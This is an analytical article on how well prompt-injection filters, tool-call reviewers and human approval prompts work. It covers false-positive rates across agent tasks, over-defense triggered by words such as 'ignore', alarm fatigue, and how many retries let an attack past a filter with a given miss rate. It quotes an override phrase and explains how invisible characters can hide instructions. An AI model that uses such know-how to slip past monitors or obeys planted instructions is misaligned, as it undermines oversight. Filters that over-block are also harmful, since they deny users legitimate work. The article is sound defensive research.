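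Both error rates can also change without warning. Microsoft (2026) wrote a search rule to find emails containing certain invisible characters, which attackers can use to write instructions that a model can read but people can't see. The first version flagged messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. The corrected version matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft's researchers found no instructions to an AI in the sample they examined. Scammers had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get their loan offers past spam filters. Using the daily counts and the old false-positive rate to estimate the number of attacks would have produced a large, false increase in prompt injection.

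The opposite error is also possible. If attackers use wording that the filter never flags, the flagged share stays the same no matter how many attacks they send.

Researchers who read samples of both flagged and unflagged items don't need to know the error rates in advance. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, did this for a scan of 14,353 MCP servers. Most of the problems were security weaknesses, such as servers that let anyone connect, and few were planted instructions. The scanner reported high-severity problems in 11.1 percent of servers. Kraishan labelled 294 findings by hand, calculated the precision for each type of problem, and used it to lower the figure to about 7.6 percent.

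Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in two, or 1.7 percent. He describes this share as small and treats his corrected rates as lower bounds. But the scan covered 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical of those it passed, about 4,000 unflagged files would contain a problem. The scanner reported 4,719 findings in total, including false positives. Because the estimate is based on only two cases, the true number of unflagged files with a problem could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,000.

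Rarer attacks require a much larger sample. If 1 output in 10,000 contains a planted instruction and the filter catches 90 percent of them, 1 in 99,000 unflagged outputs contains a planted instruction. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged outputs would have a 90 percent chance of finding none.

### Why the rate keeps changing

Even a perfect measurement of the attack rate would apply only to one channel at one time. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, but if only employees can write to a company's database, an attacker needs an insider, a break-in, or outside text that an employee copies in.

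Attacks also arrive in batches. *Technical Report* reports that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once. Ordinary email fraud can move faster. Microsoft (2026), in its review of second-quarter email threats, describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. It targeted people, but a sender with the same tools could plant instructions in every message, and a rate measured the day before would be useless. Planted text on the web lasts longer. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old archived copies of some affected pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained the planted text.

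A few attackers can determine the overall rate. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1 percent of their confirmed malicious skills to a single actor. Without that actor, the rate would have been about 0.07 percent instead of 0.16 percent. Such an actor could easily publish another hundred skills.

Google expects attackers to consider whether an attack is worth the effort. It suggests that prompt injection has been rare partly because it was difficult and because hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. Attacks could become more common as agents become more capable, since capable agents are better targets and attackers can use their own agents to automate the work. But if a filter stops enough attacks that they are no longer worth the effort, attackers will send fewer, which lowers the filter's precision.

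## How much legitimate work does a filter block?

A filter that rarely misjudges a single item can still interrupt a large share of tasks, because an agent reads many items during each task and the filter may misjudge any of them. How often this happens depends on the task's length and the kind of text the agent reads. Liu tested fifteen input filters on harmless tool outputs and found that, in one benchmark, the best would have interrupted none of the tasks and the worst 98 percent.

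### How errors add up over a task

Suppose a task involves *n* harmless items and the filter has a false-positive rate of *f*. The chance that the filter lets a given item through is 1 − *f*. If its errors are independent, the chance that it lets all *n* through is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the chance that it flags at least one is the remainder:

chance of a false flag in the task = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| False-positive rate | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
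|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A 1 percent false-positive rate may be tolerable for an agent that answers a question from ten emails, but at that rate a coding agent that reads 500 files and command outputs would almost never finish a task without a false flag. To keep 95 percent of tasks free of false flags, a filter needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000 if each task has 100 items, and about 1 in 10,000 if each has 500.

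The formula overstates the number of interrupted tasks when false flags cluster. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks of 100 items each, and a filter with a 1 percent false positive rate raises 1,000 false flags. If the errors are independent, they interrupt about 634 tasks. But if the filter wrongly flags one kind of record, and each task that uses such records contains 20 of them, the same 1,000 flags interrupt only 50 tasks.

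Tasks of unequal length have a similar effect. If half the tasks have one item and half have 199, the average is still 100, but a filter with a 1 percent false-positive rate would interrupt about 44 percent of tasks instead of 63 percent, because many of its false flags occur in long tasks that already have one.

The formula can also slightly underestimate the share of interrupted tasks. If no task receives more than one false flag, that share equals the average number of false flags per task. For ten items per task and a 1 percent false-positive rate, it is 10 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

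An interrupted task isn't always a lost one, since the agent may manage without the flagged item or find another route.

### Replaying tasks that contain no attacks

To measure how many tasks a filter would stop, Liu collected tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. He ran the correct tool calls that come with AgentDojo and τ-bench, using clean environments and no language model. Every flag was therefore a false positive, and no one had to label the outputs by hand. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

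The "Password updated." message that PIGuard flags comes from an AgentDojo task in which the user asks a banking agent to change a password and pay a bill. If the software drops the message, the agent doesn't learn whether the change worked, and if the software halts, the bill goes unpaid. In both cases the password has already changed, because an input filter checks a tool's output only after the tool has run. Retrying won't help because the tool will return the same message and the classifier will give it the same score.

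The table shows results for nine of the fifteen filters at their default thresholds. The "formula" column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that would contain a false flag if errors were independent and every task had the average of 3.5 outputs.

| Filter | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Formula | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
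| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 70.5% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 32.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 20.9% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 11.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

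The formula comes close for most of these filters on AgentDojo but is 11 percentage points too high for PIGuard and 20 points too high for Prompt Guard 1. Clustering of false flags within the same tasks can explain why the gap is so much larger for some filters than for others. Unequal task lengths don't explain this difference, since all the filters screened the same tasks. PIGuard's 100 false flags fell on 58 tasks, while ProtectAI v2's 102 fell on 67. ProtectAI v1 raised 12 false flags, each in a different task, which is why its measured figure is slightly above the formula's.

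Horizon-Labs, a filter trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, had low false-positive rates but still caught attacks. When Liu fixed the false-positive rate at 1 percent, Horizon-Labs caught the largest share of injected outputs on both agent benchmarks.

These figures are approximate because they come from only 97 AgentDojo tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of tasks stopped is 60 to 78 percent for ProtectAI v2 and 51 to 70 percent for PIGuard.

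The tasks are also short. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) would have stopped only 2.1 percent of them. But if it flagged outputs at the same rate in longer tasks, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false flag in about 45 percent of tasks with 100 outputs. That projection is based on two flagged outputs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 88 percent. A developer of a long-running agent would need a much larger sample to know whether the filter was usable.

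Liu points out that both benchmarks are simulations with tidy, invented records, and expects rates on real web pages and long documents to differ. A real agent also makes calls that the reference solution doesn't need, such as failed searches, and the filter may flag those too.

### Instructions that the agent should follow

AgentDojo's tool outputs rarely contain helpful instructions, so a filter that flags every instruction blocks little legitimate work on that benchmark. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that the agent can complete only by following at least one instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

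In tests with a GPT-4o agent, ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced the share of completed tasks to nearly zero. False positives may not account for all of that loss, because the published results come from runs that also contained planted attacks, and a filter that correctly drops a poisoned output also removes any useful text in it. Prompt Guard 2 instead let too many attacks through.

A filter can't always distinguish a helpful instruction from a hostile one by wording alone. Li and colleagues note that an instruction in a website's own interface is generally more trustworthy than the same text in a customer review. An input filter that receives only the text, without its position on the page, can't use that difference.

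### Trigger words and over-defense

Over-defense means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack in wording or form. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) attributes it to trigger words, which are common in attacks but also have ordinary uses. In one example, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2 classified the question as an attack, and the model's attention weights, which roughly indicate which words influenced it, were concentrated on "ignore".

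To measure the problem, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences with one, two or three trigger words each, 113 of each kind, and the researchers checked them by hand. The resulting test set, NotInject, has 339 sentences. (That it matches the number of AgentDojo outputs is a coincidence.)

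They also trained a filter of their own, InjecGuard, and compared it with existing ones:

| Filter | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged nearly every harmless sentence that contained a trigger word. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged almost none of those sentences but missed most attacks.

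Li and Liu reduced over-defense in their filter by finding words it was biased against. They gave the trained filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts around those tokens and retrained the filter from scratch with these texts added to the training data. The share of NotInject sentences flagged fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent, and detection rose from 76.0 to 77.4 percent.

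Part of the bias came from an earlier attempt to improve detection. The researchers had added 435 attack examples in formats such as emails, JSON and web pages, which raised detection from 70.2 to 76.0 percent but also raised the share of NotInject sentences flagged from 24.8 to 35.7 percent. Training a classifier on more attacks can make it flag more harmless text, unless the training data also includes harmless text that resembles the attacks.

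It is less clear how far the improvement extends. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject sentences and the corrective training texts from the same prompt, so the test closely resembled the retrained filter's training data. The retrained filter still flagged about one in seven of the other harmless prompts. It is now called PIGuard, and Liu found that the versions published under the two names gave identical scores on all his test sets. So a filter designed to reduce over-defense would have stopped 59.8 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, mostly because it flagged outputs like the password message, which contain no instructions.

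### Retraining on harmless security prompts

Shire and Kim tested whether this kind of retraining still works on harmless text from another source. On ordinary test data, their DeBERTa-v3 filter had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless prompts. They also gave it two sets of harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar subjects. One set had 872 prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, chosen by subject, not by whether any filter had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 themselves to resemble attacks.

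The filter flagged nearly half of the purpose-written prompts, as well as the third of the public ones already mentioned. Mislabelled attacks can't explain rates this high. Two people independently checked whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless. They agreed on 199, and one of them judged only three to be doubtful.

Shire and Kim next added 419 harmless examples, similar in style to the purpose-written prompts, to the training data, and retrained both of their filters:

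| Harmless prompts | DeBERTa-v3 before | DeBERTa-v3 after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Retraining almost eliminated errors on prompts like the new examples but barely changed the DeBERTa-v3 filter's results on the public prompts. DistilBERT improved somewhat on the public prompts, but the change varied too much across five training runs to be statistically significant. A developer who tested either filter only on purpose-written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. The developer could not have detected the remaining errors from the F1 score on ordinary data either, since it stayed at about 0.99 for DeBERTa-v3 and 0.98 for DistilBERT.

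Training on more examples of the same kind is unlikely to help. The researchers tried sets of 100, 200, 300 and 419 examples, and the error rate on public prompts showed no downward trend. They did not try training on examples that resembled the public prompts, so better-chosen examples might still work.

Both vocabulary and sentence structure seem to contribute to these errors. A simple set of keyword rules, included for comparison, raised no false alarms on the ordinary test data but flagged 22.9 percent of the harmless security prompts. The DeBERTa-v3 filter flagged 59.1 percent of public prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7 percent of those that didn't. Most of the prompts it wrongly flagged had scores above 0.9, so moving the threshold did not solve the problem.

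### The same filter on different text

A false-positive rate describes a filter together with a kind of text. Here are two filters' rates on five kinds of harmless text, the security prompts from Shire and Kim and the rest from Liu:

| Harmless text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|
| READMEs, emails and web pages | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Security prompts from public collections | 8.3% | 10.2% |
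| Purpose-written security prompts | 41.0% | 22.3% |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% | 0.6% |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% | 0.0% |

The two filters flag security prompts from the public collections at about the same rate, but one flags two thirds of τ-bench's outputs and the other flags none. A developer who compared them only on the security prompts would see little reason to choose one over the other.

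False-positive rates measured on ordinary prose can overstate as well as understate how much legitimate work a filter blocks. Prismor flagged 57.7 percent of the READMEs, emails and web pages but only 6.5 percent of AgentDojo outputs. Another filter, Qualifire Sentinel, flagged 18.2 percent of the ordinary prose, 0.9 percent of AgentDojo outputs and nothing from τ-bench.

Results on one agent benchmark were a better guide to results on the other. Liu ranked the filters by false-positive rate on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of filters are in the same order in both. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.67, so about five in six pairs kept their order.

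Filters can rank similarly on two benchmarks and still flag very different shares of outputs. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9 percent of outputs on AgentDojo and 4.8 percent on τ-bench, while Prismor flagged 6.5 percent on AgentDojo and 46.2 percent on τ-bench. A developer could use published results on agent benchmarks to narrow the choice of filter, but would need the agent's own tool outputs to estimate how much work the filter would block.

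A text's formatting also affects whether a filter flags it. PIGuard flagged 24.6 percent of passages from README files, which introduce software projects. Many of the flagged passages were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and when Liu removed the markup, the rate fell to 5.6 percent. AgentDojo's outputs are in YAML, a format that puts a label before each value. When Liu removed the labels from the harmless outputs in his attack test, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, and detection was almost unchanged at the default threshold.

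Shire and Kim found the reverse effect when they added formatting. Their DeBERTa-v3 filter flagged 38 percent of all their harmless security prompts, but 72 percent of those they had wrapped in JSON to imitate tool output.

Stripping markup is an easy way to reduce false positives, but if the filter reads a stripped copy and the agent reads the original, an attacker can hide instructions in the part that only the agent sees. Giving both the same stripped text is safer, but this works only if the agent can do its job without the links and tables.

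Some filters also accept a label for the source of a text. When Liu labeled the text as a tool result instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6 to 4.4 percent. Adding the user's request raised the rate to 69.7 percent, perhaps because Sheltron's developers had not trained it to use that information.

### Over-defense in tool-call reviewers

Tool-call reviewers can be over-defensive too. Just as a filter may react to a trigger word, a reviewer may flag a call because its tool often appears in attacks, such as one that deletes files or sends money. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small reviewer on groups of examples designed to prevent this shortcut. Within each group, the agent reaches the same point in a task, then takes a dangerous action in one example and a safe action in another. A further example uses the same tools for an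 innocent purpose.

After the first stage of training, the reviewer was still much better at recognising dangerous actions than safe ones. The second stage gave more weight to whichever kind it was currently judging less accurately. Compared with the standard version of the same training method, this narrowed the gap in accuracy from 13 to 8 percentage points. It also raised the share of tasks that the agent completed by up to 6.7 points, while successful attacks rose by only 0.3 points.

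On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the finished reviewer cut the success rate of attacks by 77.3 percent and the average share of tasks completed by 2.8 percentage points. Liu calculated a far larger loss of tasks for both PIGuard and ProtectAI v2, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Zheng and colleagues ran a live agent and counted the tasks it finished, whereas Liu counted every task with a flagged output as lost.

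### Whose work suffers most

False positives affect some users more than others, and people who write about attacks are among the worst affected. Shire and Kim trained a simple word-based classifier that flagged two requests from users who were trying to prevent attacks. It gave an attack score of 0.717 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" would be risky in a legal research tool, and 0.850 to a request for help making such a tool resist hijacking.

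Writers and readers of technical documentation have a similar problem, because documentation is full of commands. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested three combined defences on AI systems that look up passages before answering a question. The defences wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of 500 harmless passages, mostly ones that resembled instructions, such as descriptions of system commands. If errors were independent, an answer that drew on five harmless passages would have about a 25 percent chance of including a false flag. Software developers also rely on README files, which contain the markup that PIGuard often flags.

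The affected group can be harder to predict. The word-based classifier flagged 25.2 percent of harmless legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights, but no more than 1.2 percent of medical, financial or programming texts. DistilBERT averaged about the same rate on the legal texts, though its results varied widely between training runs.

An overall false-positive rate can hide a concentration of false positives in one kind of work. Suppose 2 percent of the legitimate items a company screens are about security, and its filter flags 31.4 percent of those but only 0.4 percent of everything else. The overall rate would be about 1 percent, yet more than 60 percent of the false flags would fall on security items. The filter would block nearly a third of the security team's material, while most other employees would hardly notice it. Because a classifier gives the same text the same score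 each time, the filter would block the same material whenever the team resubmitted it.

Li and Liu warn that NotInject could underestimate over-defense in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance, because its sentences don't cover the range of harmless text that people in those fields use.

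## How well do people judge a stream of mostly false flags?

Too many false positives also make people stop looking. Axelsson believed that low precision would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiment to support this, but he mentioned old security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm system is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards lax. He did not say what precision an officer would tolerate.

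Later studies partly support him. People often miss more targets when targets are rare, and in one large test, participants approved most of the dangerous commands that a coding agent proposed. But researchers have seldom separated the effect of rarity from the effects of boredom, haste or long sessions.

### Security analysts and their alarms

Many organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alarms from intrusion detectors and other tools. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst's impression that 99 percent of alarms were false. The analyst added, "but we still have to look at them". Experiences varied, with one survey respondent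 finding a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated and another finding 50 in every 200.

Most of the alarms behind the 99 percent figure were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold drop tables, a type of folding table, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks. An over-defensive tool-call reviewer makes a similar mistake when it flags a deletion that the user asked for.

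Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking mostly false alarms can wear analysts out and eventually desensitise them. They cite the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. A malware detector that Target had recently installed for $1.6 million raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have distrusted the alarm, but the case doesn't prove that earlier false alarms were the reason.

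Kokulu and colleagues, however, reported in 2019 that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem. This may conflict less than it seems to with the finding that analysts mind them, because an analyst who considers an alarm correct even when harmless activity set it off won't complain of a false positive.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well 12 full-time analysts judge alarms, which interviews don't measure. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own security operations centre. They reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83 percent), but gave both the right verdict and a correct explanation in only 22. In one case, a developer's ordinary network traffic had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts rightly dismissed it, but only one could explain why it was harmless.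 Some said it just felt normal, but an attack that resembled routine work might feel normal too.

Two of the six cases were real threats, so this test can't show how analysts perform when threats are rare. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, varied the share of false alarms directly. They recruited volunteers at a university and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time, and decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. For one group, half the alarms were false. For the other, 43 of the 50 were false, or 86 percent. These are the median results:

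| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that the volunteer escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were right | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop in the second row is close to what Bayes' theorem predicts if people's judgement stays the same. A volunteer who escalates 78 percent of real alarms and 20 percent of false ones in both groups has a precision of 80 percent in the first group and 39 percent in the second.

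A more informative difference is that volunteers who saw more false alarms spent longer on each alarm. If anything, they had become more cautious, and one reported escalating doubtful alarms so that no threat would be missed. The median share of real alarms they escalated barely changed, and the mean fell from 78 to 69 percent, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

A session of under 20 minutes may be too short to cause fatigue, and one real alarm in seven is far from rare. Layman and Roden cite a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which detection suffered only when 99 percent of the emails were harmless. They also describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues that varied the share of real alarms in training. People who trained with 52 percent real alarms later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained with 12 percent. Both groups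 took the same final test, so the difference came from their training, which gave the second group less chance to learn what an attack looks like.

In other experiments that Layman and Roden review, researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, and the operators obeyed it about that often. None of those experiments tested a rate as low as 1 percent, the precision of the filter in the million-output example. If the pattern held at that rate, and reviewers couldn't tell real flags from false ones, they would act on about 100 of the 10,098 daily flags and stop about one of the 99 attacks the filter caught. Reviewers who can check a flag against other evidence should do much better. Without such evidence, operators tend either to obey every alarm or to ignore them all.

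### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied rarity itself in more depth, mostly by asking people to find objects in pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among overlapping photographs. They missed 7 percent of the tools when 50 percent of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which lists many replications.

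In another experiment, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20 percent of them when half the bags contained one, and about 40 percent of the same objects when 2 percent did, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The article illustrates the two conditions as 20 threats in 40 bags and 20 in 1,000, so the volunteers who saw rare threats probably also had a much longer task.

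*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Mammogram readers missed 30 percent of cancers that researchers had slipped into their normal clinical work, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people who search for rare targets typically catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They seem to give up sooner when they haven't found a target, and to demand stronger evidence before they report one, which is equivalent to raising a filter's threshold.

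Researchers disagree about how much of this effect is due to haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last response, and many of the misses disappeared. These people had seen the target but had already pressed the usual key. A similar correction would help an agent's user only if the software waited briefly before running an approved command. The effect has been harder to reduce in more difficult searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared targets that appeared 10 and 50 percent of the time in a study of 60 people, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A chance to correct the last answer would do little for someone who never noticed the target.

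People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Cox contrasts the usual increase in misses with an opposite effect, in which people count more things as targets as clear examples become scarce, and examines whether feedback helps determine which effect occurs. A user who approves an agent's commands usually gets no feedback on a miss until something breaks.

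Feedback is also the basis of a possible remedy, the probe trials in the January 2026 paper. In these trials, a researcher plants known targets among the ordinary items. A company could plant fake dangerous commands in the same way, which would raise the share of prompts worth denying and measure how many of the fakes its staff catch.

These experiments are only a rough guide to approval prompts. A volunteer searching for knives has no other task, but a programmer approving commands is trying to get something else done. The programmer may also read every word of a command and still not understand what it will do.

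### Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or modified a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and warned that "approval fatigue" led people to stop paying close attention. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97 percent. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated the share, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful.

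Careful users would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the agent's actions were safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100 percent, so the two are hard to tell apart by approval rate.

Anthropic compares the 3 percent of prompts that users reject with the 39 percent of plans they reject when the agent sets out its approach before starting work. The higher rate for plans shows that users do read some requests and push back on them. The difference is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because people can reject a plan when they prefer another design, and a plan may contain far more to object to than a command that runs some tests.

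Users' settings are stronger evidence that they want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be from about 24 to 48 percent.

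62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of this may be sensible, since a user whose agent works on a disposable machine has little to protect. The figures don't separate such users from people who were tired of the prompts.

### People and the automatic reviewer on the same commands

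To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic tool-call reviewer.

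The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the reviewer caught 937, or 89 percent. The reviewer blocked 800 that a tester approved, and testers stopped six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

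If either the reviewer or the tester could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, so the commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

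The order of the two checks also matters. Some products ask a person to confirm or overrule a reviewer's flag. If the testers had made the final decision on every command the reviewer blocked, and had judged as they did in the study, both checks would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13 percent. Real users would probably do better, since they would see fewer prompts and, unlike the testers, would know that each one had raised suspicion.

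Performance also fell over a session. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This supports Anthropic's view that approval becomes a habit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because every session had exactly one dangerous prompt and no tester had seen one before it. Measuring that effect would require keeping the sessions equally long and varying the share of dangerous prompts. It's also unclear from the post whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

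There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic makes the reviewer and had already decided to turn it on by default when it published the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have clicked through prompts they would have read at work. The swapped command may also have had little to do with the task, which would make it easier to spot than an overeager action that resembles what the user asked for.

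The post gives no false-positive rate for the testers or the reviewer in these sessions, so readers can't tell how well either separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the testers denied 3 percent of harmless prompts, the same rate at which Claude Code's users deny prompts in general, their likelihood ratio would be only about 4.5, but Anthropic didn't publish enough to calculate the real figure.

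Anthropic also studied real work, where users had something to lose. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic reviewer. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had different work. The sample also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary ones.

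None of these results describes people who read every command carefully. Anthropic conceded in a March post that the automatic reviewer was arguably a step backwards for such people, and in an August post it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Neither post reports how many dangerous commands a careful reviewer catches.

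## Is catching 99 percent of attacks good enough for security?

A filter that catches 99 percent of attacks can prevent most of the harm from people who send the same text to everyone and move on, but it does much less to stop someone determined to reach a particular target. The detection rate on a test set can be the same in both cases, so neither the 89 percent Anthropic reports for its tool-call reviewer nor a rate of 99 percent is enough to tell whether an agent is safe to use.

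### Why Willison calls 99 percent a failing grade

The best-known argument against relying on filters comes from Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name. As Willison argued in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), attackers will find even a 1 percent gap in a system's protection. He gave the argument its usual form in a talk, *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (2023), where one slide read "99% is a failing grade". Taken together, his statements rest on four premises:

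1. Attackers choose what they send. They can look for wording that the filter handles badly.
2. They can try again after a failure.
3. One success can be enough. If an agent sends private data to an attacker, blocking the next attempt doesn't bring the data back.
4. Other people can reuse an attack that works. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk in late 2023, Willison said that whoever finds one might keep it in reserve, sell it, or post it on Reddit for thousands of people to use at once.

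He concludes that a high average detection rate on a test set doesn't limit the risk. The average gives every attack in the set equal weight, but an attacker who has found one text that the filter misses can send only that text, and the filter will then catch none of that attacker's attempts.

Catching 99 percent may be excellent for random faults, unlike attacks. A checksum, for example, is a short number that a sender calculates from a message so the receiver can tell whether it arrived intact. If the checksum has 128 possible values, about 1 in 128 badly garbled messages will match it by chance, so it catches 99.2 percent of them. But someone who knows the formula can write an altered message that matches every time, and the checksum then catches none of the changes.

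### How many tries does a 1 percent miss rate allow?

If a filter misses a share *m* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

With a 1 percent miss rate, the chance is 50 percent after 69 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 458. Lowering the miss rate raises these numbers in proportion:

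| Miss rate | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 46,049 |

The formula is the same as for false flags in a long task, with the miss rate in place of the false-positive rate.

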